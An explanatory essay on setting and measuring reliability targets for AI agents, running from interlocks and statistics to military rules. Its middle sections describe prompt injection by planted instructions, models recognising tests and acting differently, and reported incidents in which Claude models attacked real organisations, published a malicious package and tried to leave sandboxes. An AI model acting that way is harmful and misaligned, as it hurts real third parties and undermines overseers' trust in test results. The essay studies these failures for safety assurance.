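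Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check is enough for an agent, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms. One check can compare its plan with the instructions before it sets off, another can detect that a room is closed for a medical procedure, and a third can limit its speed as it moves. These checks guard against different dangers, so one cannot make up for another's failure, and their failure probabilities add instead of multiplying. If each check works 99 per cent of the time and nobody knows how their failures are related, the probability that all three work could be as low as 97 per cent.

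### Dividing a target at a depot

Suppose an agent at a chemicals depot plans the loads for 200 lorries a day and dispatches them. A dispatch is dangerous if the lorry carries two substances that react with each other, and the depot tolerates one such dispatch in ten years. The agent makes 730,000 dispatches in that time, so the limit is about 1.4 dangerous dispatches per million. To demonstrate that the agent alone meets this limit, the depot would need about 2.2 million dispatches without a dangerous one, which would take thirty years.

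The depot therefore installs an interlock. A scanner reads the label on every drum, a small program looks up each pair of substances in a table, and the gate stays shut if any pair is forbidden. If the interlock misses one dangerous load in 1,000, the agent is allowed up to 1.4 dangerous loads per 1,000 tasks. By the zero-failure rule, about 2,200 tasks without a dangerous failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent meets this limit.

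The calculation assumes that the interlock is no more likely to miss the agent's dangerous loads than any others. But if a supplier puts the wrong label on a drum, the agent plans the load from that label, the scanner reads the same label, and the gate opens. If 1 per cent of the agent's dangerous failures also defeat the interlock in this way, dangerous dispatches will be eleven times as frequent as the target allows. The table shows the effect of different percentages, and how much more testing the agent would need to bring the depot back within the target.

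| Agent's dangerous failures that also defeat the interlock | One dangerous dispatch every | Clean test tasks needed to restore the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | about 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 5 years | about 4,400 |
| 1% | 11 months | about 24,000 |
| 10% | 5 weeks | about 220,000 |

This share is difficult to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the interlock misses less than one in 1,000 of the agent's own dangerous loads, the depot would have to see it block about 3,000 of them in a row. An agent that produces 1.4 dangerous loads per 1,000 tasks would need about 2.2 million tasks to produce that many, and the interlock was meant to avoid the need for that many test tasks. Engineers could instead test the interlock on 3,000 invented loads in a few days, but those loads would probably have correct labels, in which case the test would not reveal failures caused by incorrect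 ones.

Butler and Finelli similarly concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very low failure rates. The case for an interlock therefore rests on its design. The depot's engineers would look for everything the agent and the interlock share, such as labels, databases, network connections and power supplies, and remove what they could. A sensor that identifies a drum's contents without using the label would remove the most obvious shared cause of failure.

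The agent's failure rate also determines which reliability measure applies to the interlock. At 1.4 dangerous loads per 1,000 tasks, the gate has to stop a lorry about 100 times a year. That is far too often for the low-demand column of the SIL table, where one miss in 1,000 would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The depot's engineers would normally use the per-hour column. If the scanner breaks unnoticed, a dangerous load will typically arrive within a few days, so each breakdown leads to about one dangerous dispatch. One breakdown in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly too frequent even for SIL 1.

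Frequent testing changes this. If staff scan a forbidden pair of sample drums every morning, a scanner that breaks once in ten years will be out of order for about half a day per decade. Breakdowns would then cause it to miss about one dangerous load in 7,300. The total allowance is one in 1,000, so most of it would remain for mistakes in the program or the table. A test every few months would be nearly useless, because the agent would usually expose the fault first.

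The agent and the interlock may have to share the target with other causes of harm, such as a driver loading the wrong drum after the gate check. Dong and colleagues derive each component's requirements by searching systematically for hazards and then building a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to each hazard. Where any one failure is enough to cause the harm, engineers add the probabilities instead of multiplying them. If driver errors used up half of the depot's allowance, the agent's permitted failure rate would halve and the number of clean test tasks required would double to about 4,400.

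An interlock also measures the agent continuously. The gate should stop about eight lorries a month. If it stops twenty, the agent or its work has probably changed, and the depot would learn this from loads that never left the yard. The count leaves out dangerous loads that the interlock misses, so a steady count doesn't prove that the shared failures are under control.

### Dangers that no interlock can check

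The depot's interlock works because the danger can be described precisely, sensors can detect it in time, and a closed gate is safe. Some tasks cannot be stopped safely. If an agent dispatches ambulances, blocking a doubtful dispatch may kill the patient. An interlock could transfer the call to a person or apply a simple fallback rule, such as sending the nearest free ambulance, but this fallback would need its own reliability target.

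Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. A rule that blocks refunds above £500 does not stop an agent from paying £400 to the same person fifty times. Engineers can deal with this by limiting the total per customer and per day. Such limits work for money, speed, temperature and other quantities that a simple program can add up or measure. Limits that prevent leaks of confidential information are much harder to write, because an agent could spread a leak over several innocent-looking messages.

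Advice is the hardest output to safeguard. Suppose the depot's manager asks the agent whether a lorry's brakes can wait another month for inspection, and it wrongly says yes, with a convincing explanation. The agent has sent only text, so an interlock has no forbidden action to block. A checker would need to know the condition of the brakes and understand what it implies, which is as hard as giving the advice. A second model could attempt this, but it might accept the same explanation, and so might a human reviewer.

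Engineers can sometimes use an interlock to guard against bad advice. The depot could keep the gate shut for any lorry whose brake inspection is overdue, whatever the agent has told the manager. But someone has to think of each rule beforehand, and Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. An agent that only plans loads may need a few dozen rules. One that answers any question from a manager can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed, and the depot's only protection against those harms is a low failure rate in the agent itself.

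## Do failure statistics hold when an agent is attacked or recognises a test?

The depot could estimate its agent's failure rate from trial loads, but the estimate would apply to next year's loads only if the trial loads came from the same conditions as the real ones and nobody was choosing loads because the agent gets them wrong. Every calculation from failure counts, including the zero-failure rule, depends on these two assumptions. They fail when an attacker searches for the agent's weak points, or when the agent recognises a test and behaves differently.

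### Attackers choose the demands

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, can therefore plant instructions there. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a fraudster might send the refund agent a complaint that includes an instruction to pay a different account.

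Suppose an email containing planted instructions makes an agent send a wrong payment 1 per cent of the time, independently of other attempts. An attacker who sends 100 such emails, at almost no cost, has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A failure rate averaged over normal use would barely reflect this danger. If one message in a million were an attack, planted instructions would add only one wrong payment per 100 million messages.

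Real attempts are not independent. In its November 2025 system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that planted instructions on one benchmark succeeded about 5 per cent of the time with one attempt, 34 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. A plausible reason is that difficulty varied widely between scenarios, as it does between METR's tasks. Newer models may resist better, but a success rate for single attempts would still be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

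Evaluators can also measure resistance by the effort an attack takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every leading model it tested. But the time its staff needed to find a general method rose about fortyfold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

### What security standards specify instead

Engineering standards mostly keep deliberate attacks out of their failure-rate targets. Where malicious action is foreseeable, IEC 61508 calls for a separate analysis of security threats and points to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial security. IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the kind of attacker the system should withstand. Aviation and the car industry also have separate security standards, DO-326A and ISO/SAE 21434.

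| Security level | Kind of violation | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate, by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to such systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to such systems | High |

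A claim about an agent could take a similar form. The shop could claim that an attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance of obtaining a payment from a given version of the refund agent in 100 attempts, after which the shop blocks him. The claim would cover attackers who can email the agent but cannot change its instructions or the shop's records. The unit of exposure is now the whole campaign of 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would need to have less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success for the claim to hold.

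By the zero-failure rule, the shop would need 59 unsuccessful campaigns, or 5,900 attempts, to support this claim with 95 per cent confidence. It would be hard to find 59 attackers who are as skilled as the claim assumes and who do not all try the same things. One team running 59 campaigns could overlook the same weakness every time. The claim would also no longer be valid once somebody published a better attack, even if the agent had not changed.

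Some protections do not depend on the model's resistance to attack. If the shop blocked each sender after three attempts, a fraudster with one address and a 1 per cent chance per attempt would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Most fraudsters, however, can get more addresses. The interlock on payments to unfamiliar accounts would also still work, as long as the attacker cannot alter the shop's record of the right account.

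### Agents that recognise tests

Test environments often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented company names or messages that read as if a model wrote them. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) also mentions inconsistent data and tool responses. In December 2026, AISI reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

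A model may consider that it is being tested without being sure of it, and this affects the failure statistics only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose an agent fails on 1 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect a test and never fails when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but never in normal use, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.04 per cent, a twenty-fifth of the true rate.

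A cautious assessor could count only the runs in which the agent did not raise the possibility that it was being tested. A thousand runs without a failure would normally support an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. At AISI's figure, only 40 of those runs would count, which raises the limit to about 7 per cent. Even that may be too low, because a model does not always write down that it has recognised a test.

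Anthropic has tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognises a test without saying so in writing. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, this activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. An assessor would need both estimates to correct a failure rate.

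Recognising a test could bias the measured failure rate in either direction. A model might be more careful because it suspects it is being watched, so tests would understate the danger. It might also be more reckless because it believes nobody can get hurt, and tests would then overstate the danger, provided the model can tell a simulation from the real world.

### Real systems that models treated as simulations

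Claude models failed to distinguish real systems from simulated ones in several cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target.

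In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer accepted this explanation. Researchers had shown copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1 per cent of them.

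The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the simulation stayed at about 45 per cent. It gave up that route only when the text stated explicitly that the server was on the public internet. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission. An operator's note prohibiting access stopped it completely.

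These incidents suggest that bad behaviour in a test should count even if the model thought nothing was real. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume this when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studies a separate incident during AISI's own testing and recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. The paper reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, the model answered that doing so would harm real people.

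Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence because it can mislead in more ways. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of failures this severe. None had combined a cybersecurity task with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the environment was real. In terms of the failure formula, the audits had left out the demands on which the models failed.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these conditions. In one scenario, models could solve a cybersecurity task only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, they could not complete ordinary programming work without crossing the boundary of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach.

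| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, cybersecurity task | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank differently in the two scenarios. A buyer who looked only at programming work would choose Mythos 5.1, which was worse than Sonnet 4.6 at the cybersecurity task.

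None of these percentages is a failure rate in use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also does not know how often such conditions arise in real work. A rate of 33 per cent would mean 330 severe failures per million tasks if such conditions arose in one task in 1,000, but only about three if they arose in one in 100,000.

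The improvement since Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret. In these tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. For AISI's incident, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would also improve behaviour in use, but if the newer models merely recognised the test, some of the improvement could disappear outside it.

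### Field data and unannounced tests

Developers can avoid much of this problem by counting failures in real use, where there is no test to recognise. They can also make tests harder to notice. The shop could replay last month's refund requests against a copy of its ledger, or mix artificial requests in with real ones. This should work well for measuring ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two customers with the same name. The replayed requests came from real customers, so the agent has little reason to treat them differently.

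The shop could also measure how recognising a test affects the agent's failure rate by running the same requests with and without obvious signs of a test. This takes many runs if failures are rare. If removing the signs doubled the failure rate from one to two in 1,000, the shop would need about 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Field data have a different weakness: they include only the failures that somebody notices. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so an incident from January was not discovered until August. A second search covered 481 million records, including training runs, and found no other cases as severe.

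Those four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one per 70 million records. In most of those records the model had no opportunity to do such harm, so the low rate is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs when AISI deliberately left the internet connected during a difficult cybersecurity test. That test ran without the released models' safeguards, so its rate does not describe normal use either.

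Staging an unannounced test of a rare and dangerous situation is much harder than replaying refunds, because the tester needs an environment that looks completely real but where nothing the agent does can hurt anyone. Field data contain few such situations, and by the time one appears, the harm may already have happened. A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent can withstand attackers. A shop that no capable fraudster has targeted yet may have no wrong payments on record, but that could change within a day of the first serious attempt.

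### Assurance by judgement

Where failure counts are unreliable, developers rely on qualitative arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developer did not intend. It rates the risk as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the change.

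The report claims that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has not discovered, is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they are at least partly independent, but they could share a common-cause failure. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which the report lists as a limitation, the evidence from both current and earlier models could be too favourable.

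METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

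A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Thresholds defined in words leave room for this kind of disagreement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by feel, and asks what figure would have crossed its threshold for biological risk. He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

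A reasoned judgement can take account of evidence that does not fit into a failure count, such as what a model is unable to do, but engineers cannot use it in the calculations that a safety target requires. The depot can multiply a failure rate of 1.4 in 1,000 by an interlock's miss rate of one in 1,000 and compare the result with a limit, which it could not do if the failure rate were given only as "low". METR's judgement may also soon be out of date, because it depends mostly on what Anthropic's models could not do in July 2026, and a more capable model would need a new assessment.

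## Could a numerical target replace human approval of a military agent's actions?

Armed forces set numerical limits on some dangerous failures and require people to authorise certain actions. If an agent's failure rate were low enough, a commander might not need anyone to approve its actions. Three American rules show how numerical limits have worked in military use so far.

### Accidental nuclear detonation

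The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives three limits for every American nuclear weapon. In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, such as an aircraft crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million. If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million.

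Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, his history of these limits, that there was confusion for years in the 1960s about what a stated probability covered. It was unclear whether it applied to one weapon or all of them, to a year or a lifetime, and whether it included the chance of the accident itself. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, settled these points in 1968. The United States then had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, so a limit of one in a billion per weapon allowed a chance of about 3 in 100,000 for the whole stockpile.

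No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. The Department of Defense says that all its warheads meet the limits, but the accident record cannot demonstrate this. By the zero-failure rule, even 100 accidents without a detonation would support an upper limit of only about 3 per cent on the chance of detonation per accident. Some accidents also came close to causing a detonation. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

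Sandia's safety engineers concluded that they could not estimate the probabilities from accidents, so they changed the design. They enclosed the parts that cause detonation in a barrier against electrical energy. A signal can pass the barrier only through "strong links", mechanical switches that open for one complex pattern and lock if they receive another. The weapon also cannot detonate without a "weak link", a part that melts well before the barrier does, so a fire disables the weapon first. Engineers reach one in a million by combining such independent subsystems, so the claim depends on an argument about design, like the one for the chemical depot's interlock. In 1990, more than twenty years after Walske set the limits, only half the stockpile had the new design.

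The limits apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. One of those signals has to come from a person, because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The one-in-a-billion figure covers detonations that nobody ordered. It has never replaced the decision to use the weapon, and engineers meet it partly by requiring a person's signal.

### The 1 per cent limit on cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In July 2008 the Department of Defense announced in *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* that, by 2018, 99 per cent of these small bombs would have to explode on contact. The policy allowed no waivers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*. The military would have had to give up almost its whole active stockpile,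 according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017).

Thirteen months before the limit was due to take effect, the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, replaced it with a policy that lets commanders exceed 1 per cent in extreme situations and sets no deadline for better munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022). A Pentagon spokesman told Inside Defense (*DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*) that giving up the existing stock would have left a gap "risking much greater military and civilian casualties in a conflict".

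This target was much easier to check than the nuclear one, because testers can drop thousands of small bombs and count the duds. But the dud rate depends on where the bombs land. Manufacturers have claimed rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while mine-clearance teams, who work on soft ground and among vegetation, have often reported 10 to 30 per cent. According to the Pentagon, the munitions that the United States sent to Ukraine in 2023 had a dud rate of up to 2.35 per cent, so they would have failed the 2008 test.

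The Pentagon set its own limit and withdrew it when compliance became expensive, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that cannot meet the one-in-a-billion limit has to persuade a separate regulator.

### MIL-STD-882E and software

The Pentagon's general safety standard for its equipment, MIL-STD-882E (2012), rates each hazard by its severity and its probability over the life of an item. Its example probability scale runs from "frequent", at least one in ten, to "improbable", below one in a million. The two ratings together give a level of risk, which determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. Even an improbable hazard counts as medium risk if it could kill someone. The standard does not forbid any level of risk outright, so it contains no target for a system to meet.

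Like the civil standards, MIL-STD-882E does not rely on failure probabilities for software. Developers instead classify software by how much control it has, and this class and the severity of the hazard determine how much work they must do. The table shows the work required for a hazard that could kill someone.

| Class | The software's role | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls a hazardous function, and nothing can intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
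| Semi-autonomous | Controls the function, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant safeguards | The same, without the analysis of code |
| Influential | Supplies information for an operator's decisions | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
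| No safety impact | Has no role in the hazard | None |

Requiring a person to approve an agent's commands could move the agent from the first row to the third, where the only work the developers avoid is analysing the code. If they leave out work that the first row requires, the standard rates the software's contribution to the risk as high. Nobody can analyse a model's weights as if they were code, so a senior official would probably have to accept a high risk for any autonomous language-model agent, even one that had done very well in tests.

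### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often describe American policy that way. It also permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

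Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces use them. Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks don't need this approval if an operator supervises them and they aim only at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the approval requirement when there is an urgent military need.

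The officials therefore approve a type of weapon for stated conditions, and the weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or environment change substantially. A language-model agent whose provider replaces the model every few months might need reviewing almost continuously.

The directive contains no failure rate. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy but does not say what the thresholds are. Its definition of failure is unusually broad, covering human error, jamming, decoys and other enemy action as well as faults. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", a far looser standard than reducing risk to the lowest achievable level.

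In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied personnel at risk, and asked how the secretary would prevent this if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Tan also notes that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how operators use them.

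None of these public rules sets a failure rate for language-model agents. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable but gives no number. It orders agencies to produce standard test methods and a classified annex, either of which could contain figures that the public will not see. British and NATO policy also relies on phrases such as "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. A Senate bill would require human supervision, ways to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a weapon selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Those reports could eventually supply the counts needed to calculate a failure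 rate.

Many military uses of language-model agents fall outside the directive because it excludes cyber operations and anything that is not a weapon system. An agent that drafts a list of targets for officers may not count as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors, decisions and strikes should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

### The reviewer's miss rate

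Suppose an agent studies drone footage and proposes vehicles to strike, and in one proposal in 1,000 the vehicle belongs to civilians. If an officer must approve each proposal, the officer becomes a second component of the system, whose miss rate is the share of the agent's dangerous errors that the officer approves. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, one proposal in 10,000 leads to a wrong strike. At 50 per cent, one in 2,000 does. To reach a target of one in a million, the officer could miss only one error in 1,000.

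Published estimates suggest that few reviewers are that good. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook for the US nuclear industry (1983), which relies largely on expert judgement, assumes that someone who checks routine work against written material misses 10 per cent of errors. The figure falls to 1 per cent if the checker has to take separate measurements, and rises to 50 per cent for a second person who checks along with the first. An officer who watches the footage is closer to the 1 per cent case than one who reads the agent's summary, since an error in the summary would mislead the officer as well as the agent.

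Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. If officers missed an agent's errors at the same rates, cutting its error rate from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce the share of its actions that are undetected errors from 1.6 to 0.3 per cent, which is about a fivefold reduction instead of a tenfold one. The experiment did not test anything as rare as one in 1,000.

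A machine's advice can weaken human judgement further. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), people flying a simulated aircraft responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events when they had only their instruments. With an automated aid that failed to mention those events, the figure was 59 per cent, although the instruments were still there. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

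None of these people was a soldier reviewing a language-model agent, so the exact figures may not apply to that case. The closest military case is worrying, though it involves a different kind of AI. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said they did this knowing that about a tenth of its choices were mistaken. The Israeli army disputed this account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

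Human review can even reduce accuracy, because people also reject correct proposals. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better, so the case for human review may weaken as agents improve.

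An armed force can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting faulty proposals among the real ones, as airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. If an officer catches all 29 planted errors, the miss rate is below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Frequent planted errors also keep reviewers alert, so the measured miss rate will be too low unless the planting continues in service.

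### What approval adds

A person may notice something that no test covered. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. One case does not show how often officers judge such alarms correctly, but a reliability figure for the system would not have provided the reasoning Petrov used.

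An officer who sees one strike go wrong can also halt the rest, which matters when a single fault makes an agent repeat the same error. This works only if the officer learns the result in time and has the authority to stop the remaining strikes.

The law of war is the strongest reason for keeping a person involved. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Each attack requires its own judgement, so 999 lawful strikes do not excuse an unlawful one. Under NSPM-11, commanders also remain responsible and accountable when they use AI.

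However, a person can be accountable for an agent's actions without approving each one. Under MIL-STD-882E, a named official accepts the risk of a whole system. That official has months to study the evidence, whereas an officer who has 20 seconds to approve an action may take the blame for errors that nobody could have caught in that time. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone".

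Approval alone does not limit harm. An officer could approve every strike, as the rules require, and half the strikes could still hit the wrong people. A failure rate measured after approval would reveal this because it includes the errors of both the agent and the officer. It could also be compared with the failure rate of officers working without an agent, and a failure rate can apply to actions that happen too fast for anyone to review. A force could require both a limit on wrong strikes and an officer's decision on each one, much as the nuclear rules combine a probability with a signal that only a person can enter.

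### Are the established thresholds slipping?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that military AI is weakening safety standards. They trace today's risk thresholds for defence and other safety-critical systems to engineers' risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. Governments have agreed on no such thresholds for AI. In their view, AI companies and organisations concerned with AI safety have filled the gap, citing an arms race and speculative existential risks, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. Khlaaf and West predict a race to the bottom that would harm American security too. They want the large models behind language-model agents to meet the same standards of assurance as other defence systems.

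The cluster-munition case supports the fear that military urgency weakens limits, although it did not involve AI. The claim that existing thresholds are firm is less convincing. As late as 1990, half the nuclear stockpile lacked the design meant to satisfy Walske's limits, and MIL-STD-882E never had a numerical threshold for software. An armed force that adopted an agent without the usual assurance would mostly give up the required analysis and testing. That would still be a serious loss, because a benchmark score cannot replace the analysis.

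The argument against strict reliability targets is that they can keep a worse system in use. Suppose human analysts wrongly propose a civilian vehicle once in 200 times and the agent does so once in 1,000. Over 10,000 proposals, the analysts would make 50 such errors and the agent 10. A force that keeps using analysts until an agent's error rate falls to one in a million therefore accepts 40 more errors per 10,000 proposals. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, made the same case for self-driving cars, estimating that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many thousands more deaths. The Pentagon defended its cluster munitions with the same kind of argument, but it published no figures to show that casualties would be higher without them.

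The argument is sound if somebody has measured both error rates on the same cases and the number of strikes stays the same. An agent that makes proposals ten times as fast might lead to 100,000 strikes, and so to 100 errors instead of the analysts' 50. Human error rates in war are also poorly known. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, but nobody counted how many times soldiers correctly held fire, so there is no human failure rate to compare with an agent's.

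### Wartime conditions

American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force found that the batteries had engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft had made some 41,000 flights. It estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very small failure probability could lead to deaths. The batteries were largely automatic, and the army had trained their operators to trust the software. Peacetime tests had not reproduced such heavy air traffic.

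An enemy also changes the operational profile on purpose. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", but a failure rate from such tests applies only to the countermeasures that the testers thought of. Like any attacker who can choose an agent's inputs, an enemy who finds that a certain paint pattern makes the agent mistake trucks for ambulances, or ambulances for trucks, will use it everywhere within days. The force using the agent would then have to estimate the failure rate again from combat, where it may take weeks to learn whom a strike killed.

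Much military work is more predictable than carrying out strikes. An agent that orders spare parts for trucks receives similar requests in peace and war, a wrong order is usually reversible, and the depot records what arrived. An army could set a limit on wrong orders, test the agent against past requests and let it order without approval each time, while still requiring a person's signature for ammunition or aircraft parts. The army would need to revise the limit if it moved to a new theatre or an enemy got into the ordering system. For strikes, the army would have to estimate the failure rate under conditions that the enemy is trying to change, and a commander would still have a legal duty to judge each attack, even if the estimate were good.
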